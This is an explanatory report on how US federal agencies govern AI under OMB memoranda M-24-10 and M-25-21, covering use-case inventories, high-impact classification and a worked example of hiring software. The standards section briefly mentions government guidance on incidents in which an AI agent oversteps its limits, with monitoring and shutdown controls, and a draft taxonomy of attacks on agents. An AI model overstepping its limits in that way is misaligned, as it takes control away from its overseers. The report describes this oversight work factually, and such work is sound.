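# Interim safeguards for government AI: memoranda, inventories, pilots and expiry dates before formal standards exist

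## Why agencies govern AI with provisional rules

Interim safeguards are the provisional rules that public agencies follow when they use artificial intelligence (AI) before standards bodies have settled how to test it. US federal agencies use AI in decisions about benefits, law enforcement, health care and hiring. Most of the rules for these uses come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies. These rules take the form of public lists of AI uses, minimum practices with a deadline, waivers, pilots, contract terms and expiry dates. The central memorandum is M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025.

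Hiring is one example of what these rules have to address. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, pressed agencies to speed up hiring with AI. It was also exploring AI tools for its own hiring systems, USA JOBS and USA Staffing (Robles 2026, *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*). Suppose an agency receives two thousand applications for a post, and software scores them so that a personnel specialist reads only the top hundred. Before relying on the scores, the agency should know how often the software ranks a qualified applicant below the top hundred, whether it does so more often to older applicants than to younger ones, whose applications the testers used, and what error rate is too high.

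Agencies have no formal standard for answering those questions, so officials argue instead over which category the software belongs to. OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be "high-impact". Stricter rules apply unless an official documents that the use does not meet the definition. However, OPM told agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Officials can decide which category applies without learning how well the software sorts applicants.

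### The state of AI standards

A formal standard is a technical specification that a standards body has agreed on and that can be used to test a product. To rate a fire door, for example, a laboratory mounts a sample in a furnace, raises the heat along a fixed curve and times how long the door holds. A buyer who knows nothing about fire can then rely on the rating, and a second laboratory should get roughly the same result. An equivalent standard for software that scores job applicants or flags benefit claims as fraudulent would specify which errors count, how to measure them and what level the software must reach.

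In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for supporting the development of technical standards and guidelines for AI and for keeping a risk management framework up to date. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of federal AI duties by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists both responsibilities. Agencies must adhere to AI standards, but this duty has little effect until there are standards that fit their work.

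NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide, though people sometimes mistake it for a formal standard. It sorts the work of managing risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It sets no threshold for passing, and an organization that follows it picks its own measures and decides how much risk to tolerate. Two agencies could both follow it faithfully with the same hiring software, and one could accept an error rate that the other would reject. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last revised in September 2026, lists the framework along with a concept note for a version on critical infrastructure.

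The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards jointly and have finished several. An auditor can certify a company against the best known of them, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), by checking whether the organization has policies, clear roles and a routine for reviewing its AI. A vendor can therefore hold the certificate without having an error rate for the product it is selling. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) is more relevant to product testing because it sets out methods for measuring how well a machine-learning classifier sorts cases, but it doesn't specify how accurate a classifier must be to handle disability claims. The European standards committees, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act and have fallen behind schedule.

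Standards for AI agents are further off. An agent is a system that can act on its surroundings by itself in pursuit of a goal, for example by running software tools. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent oversteps its limits without anyone having told it to. The practices range from technical controls, through monitoring and shutdown, to notifying the government. They are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also suit those that deploy them. The agencies expect the details to keep changing as new technical solutions emerge.

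Other NIST work on agents that autumn was just as preliminary. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST blog series on how computer systems should identify agents and decide what they may do. In November, NIST released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and defenses against them, which is open for comment until December 18, 2026. NIST intends the taxonomy to give later standards a common vocabulary (NIST, 2026). An agency that wants to let an agent process claims can learn from this work, but none of it includes a test that the agent could pass or fail.

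NIST measures some AI systems directly. In July 2026 it unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in select areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on measuring "uplift", the added ability that people gain from AI. Scores like these describe a model, whereas the federal rules apply to a use case, which is a specific purpose for which an agency uses an AI system. The distinction matters because a model that summarizes letters well may still be bad at ranking the people who wrote them.

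The office behind the uplift draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It still had no formal authorization from Congress in June 2026, when two House members, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, released a draft bill that would provide it, along with $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. The center's standards would be voluntary even under that draft, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

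The center has since changed its name again. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST now uses "SI" instead of "AI" in its documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies still wrote "AI". According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a defense statute, so the new term does not change which systems the memorandum covers.

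OMB had no standard to cite, so it wrote rules about procedure. M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact systems before deploying them, among other minimum practices, but it sets no metric, sample size or pass mark. Vought called the practices "an initial baseline" and encouraged agencies to keep developing their own. This approach lets an agency start at once and fit the test to its own claimants or applicants, which a general standard might do badly. However, an outsider can learn from a compliance record that the agency ran a test, but much less about whether the result was any good.

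### What an OMB memorandum can and cannot do

An OMB memorandum is an instruction from the budget office to the heads of agencies. OMB issued M-25-21 partly because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required such guidance. The memorandum applies to executive and military departments, government corporations and independent regulatory agencies, and it covers AI that a contractor develops or runs on an agency's behalf. Some duties, such as publishing an AI strategy, apply only to the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act. The memorandum does not apply to the Federal Election Commission, GAO or government-owned laboratories that contractors operate. It also does not apply to state governments, which are not federal agencies but run much of the benefits system, including Medicaid, from day to day.

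In a footnote to M-25-21, Vought wrote that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". An applicant whom the software ranked last therefore cannot sue an agency simply because it skipped one of the memorandum's practices. Agencies must still obey discrimination law and other statutes, so she may have a claim under one of those, but she would need to prove that the agency broke it.

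Enforcement stays inside the executive branch. Agencies must be ready to report on the minimum practices to OMB in periodic reviews, in the yearly inventory of their AI uses, or whenever OMB asks. How much pressure this puts on agencies depends on how closely OMB checks, and OMB works for the same president who wants agencies to adopt AI faster. In M-25-21, Vought directed agencies both to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and to stop using high-impact AI whose risks they cannot properly mitigate.

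### Orders, laws and memoranda since 2020

The rules have built up in layers, some from Congress and some from presidents. The dates here follow GAO.

| Date | Measure | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Executive Order 13960 (Trump) | Set common principles for AI in the federal government | M-25-21 still builds on it |
| December 2020 | AI in Government Act | Required OMB to guide agencies on AI | Legal basis of M-25-21 |
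| December 2022 | Advancing American AI Act | Put the inventory of AI use cases into statute | Legal basis of the inventory |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | Gave agencies more than 100 tasks on safe and responsible AI | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| March 2024 | M-24-10 | Told agencies how to govern AI and manage its risks | OMB replaced it in April 2025 |
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 (Trump) | Ordered an AI action plan and a revision of M-24-10 | Led to M-25-21 |
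| April 2025 | M-25-21 | Sets the current rules for agency use of AI | Current |

Congress asked for guidance in December 2020, but OMB took more than three years to issue even an interim version, M-24-10. Agencies went ahead without it, and by December 2023 their inventories listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. GAO found at that point that agencies could not draw up the compliance plans the law required because OMB had not yet issued the guidance.

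M-24-10 lasted just over a year. A president can rescind an order in a day, and OMB can replace a memorandum without a vote in Congress. The two statutes have been more stable, although some statutory AI duties expire on set dates. The statutes require guidance and an inventory but leave most of the content to whoever runs OMB.

By July 2025, GAO counted 94 current AI requirements that applied across the government or had government-wide implications. They came from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. They include not only safeguards but also duties to train staff, support research institutes, run a scholarship program and buy language models that meet the administration's "unbiased AI" principles. The count does not measure compliance. Agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations that GAO made to 19 agencies in its 2023 review of federal AI.

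### National security systems

M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, such as a computer system for intelligence work, military command or weapons. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI or publish an inventory, though OMB encourages them to follow the practices. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual use cases. Because the main exclusion depends on the system, not the agency, a Pentagon tool for screening civilian job applicants can still be subject to the minimum practices, but the public cannot look it up in an inventory.

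The excluded systems had their own rules until June 5, 2026, when President Trump rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. The memorandum came with a framework that banned certain uses, identified high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for them, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group.

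The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), contains no comparable framework. Trump ordered officials to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, by September 3. They were to make it as consistent as possible with rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". Standardized methods for testing and evaluating AI were due for White House review within 120 days. The old framework lapsed when Trump signed the memorandum, before officials had written its successor. Older policies remained in force, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump told the department to update within 90 days and review every year.

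Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads NSPM-11 and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn toward a "more cautious, custodial stance". The text offers support for this reading, since Trump required national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and asked for rigorous testing. EPIC objects that agencies get almost no instruction on how to protect privacy and civil liberties. NSPM-11 does forbid using AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but banning surveillance that is already unlawful adds little to existing law. Judging by the memorandum alone, EPIC has the stronger case on protecting individuals. Klare's reading better fits the provisions on security and on keeping the systems under government control.

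## How the use-case inventory works

OMB needs to know that a risky use of AI exists before it can check how an agency manages it, so it relies on the yearly inventories that agencies send it and publish in part. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director*, gives OMB a five-year duty to require agencies to list their current and planned uses, share the lists with one another where practicable, and show them to the public. Congress encouraged, but did not require, OMB to set up a central public directory, partly to help companies that want to sell to the government.

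Each entry covers one purpose, so an agency that uses the same language model to score job applicants and to summarize letters from the public has two use cases to report.

### From the agency office to the public file

Suppose a personnel office decides in April 2025 to buy software that scores job applicants. The use belongs in that year's inventory even if the office has not yet turned the software on. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) classifies a use in development or acquisition as "pre-deployment", the earliest of four stages. The use is listed whether the agency or a vendor built the software, and even if the scoring function is part of a larger personnel system. The entry moves to "pilot" if the office tries the software on a few vacancies, and to "deployed" when the software becomes part of the office's normal work. If the office later drops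 the software, the agency marks the entry "retired" in the next inventory and may leave it out after that.

Many entries never reach deployment. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's data file, gives the number of 2025 entries at each stage.

| Stage | Meaning | Entries in the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | In development or acquisition | 1,479 |
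| Pilot | In limited use as a test | 440 |
| Deployed | In active use for the agency's work | 1,040 |
| Retired | On the previous year's list, since discontinued | 314 |
| None of these | The remainder of the 3,611 entries | 338 |

Agencies reported 1,480 of the 3,611 uses in the inventory as deployed or in a pilot, so headlines that cite the full total overstate how much AI the government was running.

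Each agency's Chief AI Officer, who oversees its use of AI, maintains the inventory and depends on bureaus to report what they have. OMB tells agencies to include a use case when they are unsure whether it belongs. For the 2025 inventory, agencies had to submit their entries through an online form by December 22, 2025. They had to post the public version on their websites by January 28, 2026, as a CSV file, a plain table that software can read. OMB originally set deadlines of November 4 and December 2, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*, but moved them after a 43-day government shutdown.

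OMB at first circulated these instructions only inside the government, although it had published earlier versions. FedScoop obtained a copy, so outsiders could learn what agencies had to disclose to them and when. OMB later pointed readers to a folder of reporting instructions in *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, its page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

OMB then merged the agencies' public files into a single list, which it last updated on April 14, 2026, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. A member of the public interested in the hiring software would have waited about nine months after the purchase for the agency's own file and a year for the government-wide one. Some agencies took longer, including the Environmental Protection Agency, which first released its file on February 10. EPA's *AI Use Case Inventory* now offers a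 spreadsheet dated May 2026 and a CSV file dated April.

### What an entry contains

OMB's form for 2025 has 23 general fields, though agencies don't have to complete all of them for every use. Some fields identify the use by its name, number, responsible bureau and contact address. Others cover the problem the AI is supposed to solve, the expected benefits, the system's outputs and the date it went into operation. The agency also states who built the system, what data it was trained or tested on, whether it handles personal information and whether the agency considers it high-impact.

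One general field lists the demographic variables that the model uses as inputs. For the hiring software, the agency would say whether age is one of them. That is useful but limited, because software can rank older applicants lower without receiving their age, for instance by using their graduation year.

Nine more fields deal with risk management. OMB requires them only for uses that are both high-impact and fully deployed. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) listed 13 risk questions for any use that an agency labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The two sets overlap on seven subjects.

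| Subject of the question | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Yes, in real-world conditions | Yes, before deployment |
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Main risks or impacts, and how the agency identified them | Yes | Yes |
| Independent review | Yes | Yes |
| Ongoing monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal process | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback | Yes, from affected groups | Yes, from end users and the public |
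| Training for operators | No | Yes |
| Fail-safe against significant harm | No | Yes |
| Notice to people who deal with the AI | Yes | No |
| Choice of a human alternative | Yes | No |
| Differences in performance between demographic groups | Yes | No |
| Action without direct human involvement | Yes | No |
| Influence on decisions that could harm individuals or groups | Yes | No |
| Request for more time to comply | Yes | No |

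FedScoop linked the removal of the question on demographic groups to the Trump administration's policies against diversity, equity and inclusion programs. An applicant reading the 2025 file cannot find out whether an agency looked for differences between these groups unless the agency volunteers the information. OMB also stopped asking for contract numbers, which had let outsiders trace a system to its purchase, but it began asking for the vendor's name.

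Seven of the nine risk questions are multiple choice, and none asks for a test result, such as how many qualified applicants the hiring software missed. The questions also apply only to deployed uses, so an agency piloting the software does not have to answer any of them, even if the software is already ranking real applicants.

This limit also affects how to read the blanks in the 2025 list. AI Analytics found that about 71% of the 445 high-impact entries have no answer in any given risk field, and treats these blanks as a failure to report on safeguards. But some of those systems are not deployed, so their agencies did not have to answer. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, is a fairer test because it counts only deployed uses. It found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked at least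 some of the required risk information. The agencies may have had the safeguards in place, but they had not reported them as OMB required.

### Twenty common uses of commercial software

Much office software now includes AI, and OMB judged it impractical for agencies to report every instance separately, so it listed 20 common uses that an agency may report collectively. They include transcribing meetings, sorting email, drafting documents, summarizing long reports, writing code, searching agency information, ranking help-desk tickets, booking travel and unlocking a phone by face recognition. The agency certifies to OMB which of the 20 it has and publishes that list with its inventory. The Department of Energy (DOE) also publishes an estimated license count for each category, which gives some idea of scale.

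The Advancing American AI Act excludes common commercial products, such as word processors, from its definition of an "artificial intelligence system". However, agencies must inventory "use cases", and OMB concluded that they could not entirely omit those involving such products.

An agency must still report a common use individually if it decides the use is high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for example, listed an anomaly-detection tool from the security company Forescout as a high-impact use, according to Government Executive. Cybersecurity controls are on OMB's list of 20, but this tool also enforces its findings automatically.

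Collective reporting saves a lot of paperwork, and few people need a separate entry for every office that transcribes its meetings. But some of the categories are broad. "Generating first drafts" could mean a press release or a letter refusing someone a benefit, and the public will see the difference only if an official recognizes the letter as high-impact. General-purpose chatbots make high-impact uses harder to identify because employees can use them in ways no one planned. OMB's deputy director, Eric Ueland, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies gave a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

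### Exclusions and withheld entries

The inventories omit the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. In 2024, OMB required aggregate figures for the Defense Department's uses and for uses that other agencies withheld from the public. It dropped that requirement from the 2025 guidance.

Agencies also leave out most basic and applied research. They must list a research use if it already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved moving it into operations. In 2025, OMB added research meant to produce a particular AI application for the agency's own use. This change had a large effect on the totals.

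For everything else, an agency can withhold an entry from the public if releasing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy. The main grounds are the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which protect information such as trade secrets and some law enforcement records. If only certain details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. It may not withhold an entry just because the public never deals with the system, or to hide inefficiency, illegality or embarrassment. The public cannot check whether the grounds for withholding are sound, but OMB can because it still receives the withheld entries.

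AI Analytics found 24 entries in the 2025 file that agencies had marked as withheld, 15 of them from NASA. The total number of withheld entries is unknown because agencies may also remove an entry from the public version.

The FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service that can recognize faces, appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 one, FedScoop reported. Under the 2024 rules, an agency that had stopped using a system was supposed to keep the entry and mark it as no longer in use. The department may have decided that the use no longer met the criteria for inclusion, withheld it on legal grounds or made a mistake, but outsiders cannot tell which from the inventory alone.

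### Government-wide totals

The number of reported uses has risen every year since 2023, but the lists differ in who filed and what they had to include.

| List | Agencies listing uses | Use cases | High-impact, or rights- or safety-impacting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 710 | Not reported | – |
| 2024, as of December 17, 2024 | 37 | 1,757 | 227 | 12.9% |
| 2024, as of January 23, 2025 | 41 | 2,133 | 351 | 16.5% |
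| 2025, as of April 2026 | 41 | 3,611 | 445 | 12.3% |

Sources disagree on the number of use cases in 2023. FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* gives 710, while MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* gives 757. GAO counted about 1,200 in its review of 23 civilian agencies. The number of agencies also varies by source. Government Executive counted 56 that made a submission for 2025, but Brookings found uses listed for only 41. The other 15 probably had no individual uses to report, since agencies without AI must also notify OMB.

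The inventory grew by either 105% or 69% in 2025, depending on which 2024 count is the baseline. Government Executive used the December count of 1,757, which gives 105% but leaves out the Justice, Transportation and Education departments and the National Credit Union Administration. Those four agencies account for the entire rise to 2,133 in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) by late January. The 69% figure is better because the 105% figure counts the late filers' existing uses as new growth.

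Even the 69% increase overstates the growth in new AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had begun to report research uses that it previously left out. Without NASA in either year, the government-wide total grows by about 51%. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the list for Brookings, said the overall increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA.

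The share of high-impact uses appears to have fallen from 16.5% to 12.3%, although the number of such uses rose from 351 to 445. Part of the fall is due to NASA, which added hundreds of entries but has only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the share drops from 16.6% to 13.9%. OMB had also changed the test. The 2024 labels covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, whereas "high-impact" requires the AI's output to be a principal basis for the decision. The percentages alone therefore cannot show whether agencies' mix of uses became less risky.

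The incomplete December list could mislead in the other direction. In *AI in Action*, written before the Justice Department's entries arrived, Clare Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, put the share of rights- or safety-impacting uses at about 13%. Anyone who compares that figure with 12.3% will see almost no change.

Researchers could settle some of these questions by following individual entries from year to year. Agencies are supposed to give each use an identification number, which would make this possible. But OMB lets them delete the number from the public file, and some agencies do not maintain the numbers at all. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, which fails when an agency renames a tool.

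### What the inventory can do about risk

An inventory gives people outside the program a basis for asking questions. A congressional committee can ask why a system has no appeal process, and a reporter can ask why an entry disappeared. Auditors use inventories too. GAO asked 15 agencies to correct theirs, and Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that in September 2026 an inspector general called on the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better.

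The 2024 list also showed how often agencies needed more time to put safeguards in place. M-24-10 required agencies to stop using rights- and safety-impacting AI that lacked the required safeguards after December 1, 2024, unless they had an extension or a waiver. Martorana wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", but the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) reports 206 extensions, when agencies had listed only 227 rights- and safety-impacting uses. The public could see how common extensions were because OMB had required agencies to report them.

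Listing a system in the inventory does not mean that anyone has approved it, and a poor answer does not automatically stop its use. The duty to stop using a system comes from OMB's memorandum, and someone has to read the entry, doubt it and act. Agencies supply all the information. OMB checks submissions against the required fields, but this can catch blanks more easily than false answers, and reviewers cannot question a use that no one reported. Brookings notes that the inventories do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative.

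Agencies can also publish less from one year to the next. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the VA had described its protections for veterans in more detail in 2024. She said the VA may be taking just as much care as before, but the shorter entries gave her less confidence that it was.

A yearly list is also slow for technology that changes within months. When OMB published the 2025 list, 25 entries named Anthropic's Claude, although the administration had already ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. The form has a field for the vendor but none for the model version, so a vendor can replace the model inside the hiring software without the entry changing. OMB encourages agencies to update their public files throughout the year, and it required updates for the April 2026 deadline on high-impact uses.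 Otherwise, an agency can wait for the next inventory. Under OMB's definitions, a pilot that starts in February and ends in September may never appear, because it is no longer a pilot when the agency compiles its list and cannot count as retired if it was not on the previous one.

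## How an agency decides that a use is high-impact

The high-impact label is the most important field in an inventory entry because the minimum practices and the duty to stop noncompliant uses apply only to uses that carry it. OMB leaves this classification to the agencies. If an official concludes that a use is not high-impact, the agency does not have to meet those requirements or obtain a waiver.

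### The definition and the 15 presumed categories

Under M-25-21, a use is high-impact if it meets two conditions. The AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
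- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, such as high-value property and classified information

The second condition is usually easy to judge, since losing a job or a benefit is a material effect. Most arguments are about the first, because Vought did not define "a principal basis". Officials have to look at the AI's specific output, and the rules cover only the functions that rely on AI, not the whole computer system. If a benefits system contains a model that reads dates from scanned letters, the official classifies only the date reading.

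M-25-21 also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Critical systems | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, government facilities, emergency services, food safety and traffic control |
| Moving machines | Robots, vehicles and industrial equipment that could seriously injure people |
| Use of force | Attack or active defense that could seriously injure people |
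| Hazardous materials | Transport, design, development or use of dangerous chemicals and biological agents |
| Engineering | Design, construction or testing of equipment and structures whose failure would endanger people |
| Health care | Medical devices, diagnosis, treatment, care under public insurance, health-insurance costs |
| Government buildings | Access and security |
| Trade controls | Enforcement of sanctions and of limits on exports, investment or shipping |
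| Speech | Blocking, hiding or limiting the reach of protected speech |
| Law enforcement | Identifying suspects, forecasting crime, biometric identification, social media monitoring, location tracking, bail and parole |
| Immigration | Risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek entry or status |
| Public biometrics | Picking a person out of many in a publicly accessible place |
| Services and benefits | Applications, eligibility, fraud detection and penalties |
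| Federal employment | Screening, hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal |
| Translation | Exchanges that are legally binding or directly inform a decision |

The list is not exhaustive, so a use outside all 15 categories is still high-impact if it meets the definition.

The sentence that introduces the list applies the presumption to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the categories. Read literally, this means an official must decide whether the AI is a principal basis, the hardest question in the definition, before knowing whether the presumption applies. An official who thinks a tool merely supports a decision could conclude that the presumption never arose, and write nothing down. However, M-25-21 also requires written documentation for uses "in these categories" that do not meet the definition, which would have little purpose if the categories contained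 only AI that had already met the principal-basis condition. The better reading is that the subject matter triggers the presumption, and an official who thinks the definition does not fit then has to explain why.

### Rebutting the presumption

To rebut the presumption, "an appropriate agency official" sends the Chief AI Officer written documentation that the use does not meet the definition. The Chief AI Officer keeps a central record of these determinations and can overrule one at any time by declaring the use high-impact. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow.

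OMB can review a determination too, but M-25-21 is inconsistent about when OMB receives one. In the main text, Chief AI Officers provide determinations when OMB asks for them. In a table at the end, agencies report them every year and within 30 days of significant modifications. Neither version requires OMB to approve a determination before the agency relies on it.

M-25-21 does not specify how senior the official must be or what evidence the documentation must contain. Vought encouraged agencies to make the officials who answer for a program's results responsible for AI risk. If an agency handles classification the same way, the person who wants the tool also decides whether it needs the safeguards. That person probably knows the workflow best, but has an obvious conflict of interest.

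Some rebuttals are uncontroversial. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has a tool that checks the photos people upload when they apply online for a work permit. If a photo is too poor to print, the applicant gets an alert and can choose whether to send another. DHS had to presume that the tool affected rights because it involves biometrics and access to immigration services. Eric Hysen, then the department's Chief AI Officer, ruled that it did not meet the definition, explaining in *AI at DHS* (2024) that it has no influence on whether the applicant gets the permit. If DHS could not have rebutted the presumption, it would have had to put a photo-quality check through the same process as facial recognition.

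### How the test differs from M-24-10

Hysen followed the procedure in M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). M-24-10 used two labels where M-25-21 uses one.

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Core of the definition | Output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects; for safety, AI that directly produces an action also counts | Output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects |
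| Presumed uses | 14 for each label | 15 in all |
| Link to the decision that triggers the presumption | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI serves as a principal basis |
| Who can rebut it | The Chief AI Officer, who may not delegate the task | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
| Evidence | A risk assessment of the particular system and its context | Written documentation |
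| Report to OMB | Within 30 days | On request, or yearly according to the closing table |
| Public summary | Required | Required |

M-24-10 and M-25-21 both define these uses by whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. Only M-24-10's lists of presumed uses went further and included AI that controls or significantly influences an outcome. For example, if a model's summaries of asylum claims significantly influenced the outcome, M-24-10 presumed that the model affected rights, and only the Chief AI Officer could decide otherwise, after a risk assessment. Under M-25-21, a less senior official can make that decision and may argue that the presumption never applied. The final threshold is much the same, but it is now easier to conclude that a use falls below it.

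M-25-21 also dropped several subjects from the lists, including child protection, elections, emotion detection, cheating detection and other uses in education, and the copying of a person's voice or likeness. AI used for these purposes can still meet the definition, since a tool that assesses danger to a child, for example, may well affect health and safety. But an official who decides that such a tool falls outside the definition no longer has to explain why in writing.

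Some commenters on OMB's draft wanted a simpler design, either an exhaustive list of covered uses or risk tiers like those in the EU's AI Act. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) explains that OMB rejected both because the government has too many missions for a complete list, AI changes quickly, and the risk of a given use depends heavily on context. These are good reasons to rely on judgment, but doing so makes the result depend on who decides.

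### A worked example: scoring job applicants

The hiring software from the earlier sections scores each of two thousand applicants, and a human recruiter uses the scores to decide whom to consider for the post. That decision affects access to employment. The software is presumed high-impact, but the agency still has to determine whether the score is a principal basis for the decision, which depends on how the recruiter uses it.

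| What the recruiter does | Is the score a principal basis? |
|---|---|
| Reads only the hundred applications with the highest scores | Yes. The score is the only reason the other 1,900 applicants are out |
| Reads all 2,000, with the score shown beside each | Unclear. It depends on how far the score sways the recruiter |
| Decides on all 2,000 first, then uses the scores to look for oversights | Probably not, unless the recruiter routinely changes decisions to match |

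The same software can therefore be high-impact in one office and not in another. It saves the most time in the arrangement where it is most clearly high-impact. At five minutes per application, reading all 2,000 takes about 167 hours, while reading a hundred takes a little over eight.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, began using a comparable tool in January 2026. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates, and ICE labeled it high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). ICE had retired it by July.

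### The dispute over "a principal basis"

Agencies often argue that a tool is not high-impact if it only supports a person who makes the decision. They can cite a footnote in M-25-21, which says that AI can be part of a decision "pipeline" in a high-impact category without its output being a principal basis for the decision.

Critics reply that a summary, flag or score can settle the outcome even when a person signs the decision. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, a critique of the department's 2024 inventory, argues that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the predominant one. The word "a" supports this reading because it allows a decision to have more than one principal basis. The article also points out that people tend to defer to automated output. OMB defined this tendency as "automation bias" in M-24-10 and told agencies to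 train operators to resist it. M-25-21 still requires training but does not mention automation bias.

M-25-21 also gives the critics some support. A use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency cannot rebut the presumption just by showing that an employee reviews the output. Another passage states that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision. That passage is weaker support, because it describes the risks of AI in general and does not define "high-impact". If informing a decision were enough, the footnote about pipelines would make no sense.

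A general rule cannot settle whether a use is high-impact, so officials have to find out how much the AI's output affects the decision in practice. They could ask reviewers to decide a sample of cases without the AI and compare the results, or count how often reviewers overrule it. M-25-21 does not require either check before an official decides that a use is not high-impact. It requires testing and monitoring for high-impact uses, but these come after the agency has classified the system.

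Two of Hysen's decisions from 2024 show how much the phrase leaves to judgment. One concerned ICE's Hurricane Score, which estimated the risk that a noncitizen released from detention would stop complying with electronic monitoring. Officers treated the score as one of many factors, and it did not recommend a decision. Hysen still classified it as rights-impacting because it informed decisions about individuals. The review that followed found that ICE had not tested the score enough for bias. Hysen's team and ICE then compared the scores with who had absconded and found no demographic bias by age, gender or nation of origin.

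Hysen reached the opposite result for the surveillance towers that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates along the border. Their AI determines whether an object is a person, and agents review every image alert before acting. He said he would have decided differently if the model had predicted whether someone belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts had sent out agents automatically. Just Security correctly objects that the towers exist to start a chain of events that ends in detention. The distinction is still reasonable, because an agent can quickly see that the model has mistaken an animal for a person, while an officer cannot tell from a risk score that it is too high. Hysen told CBP to follow the minimum practices for the towers anyway.

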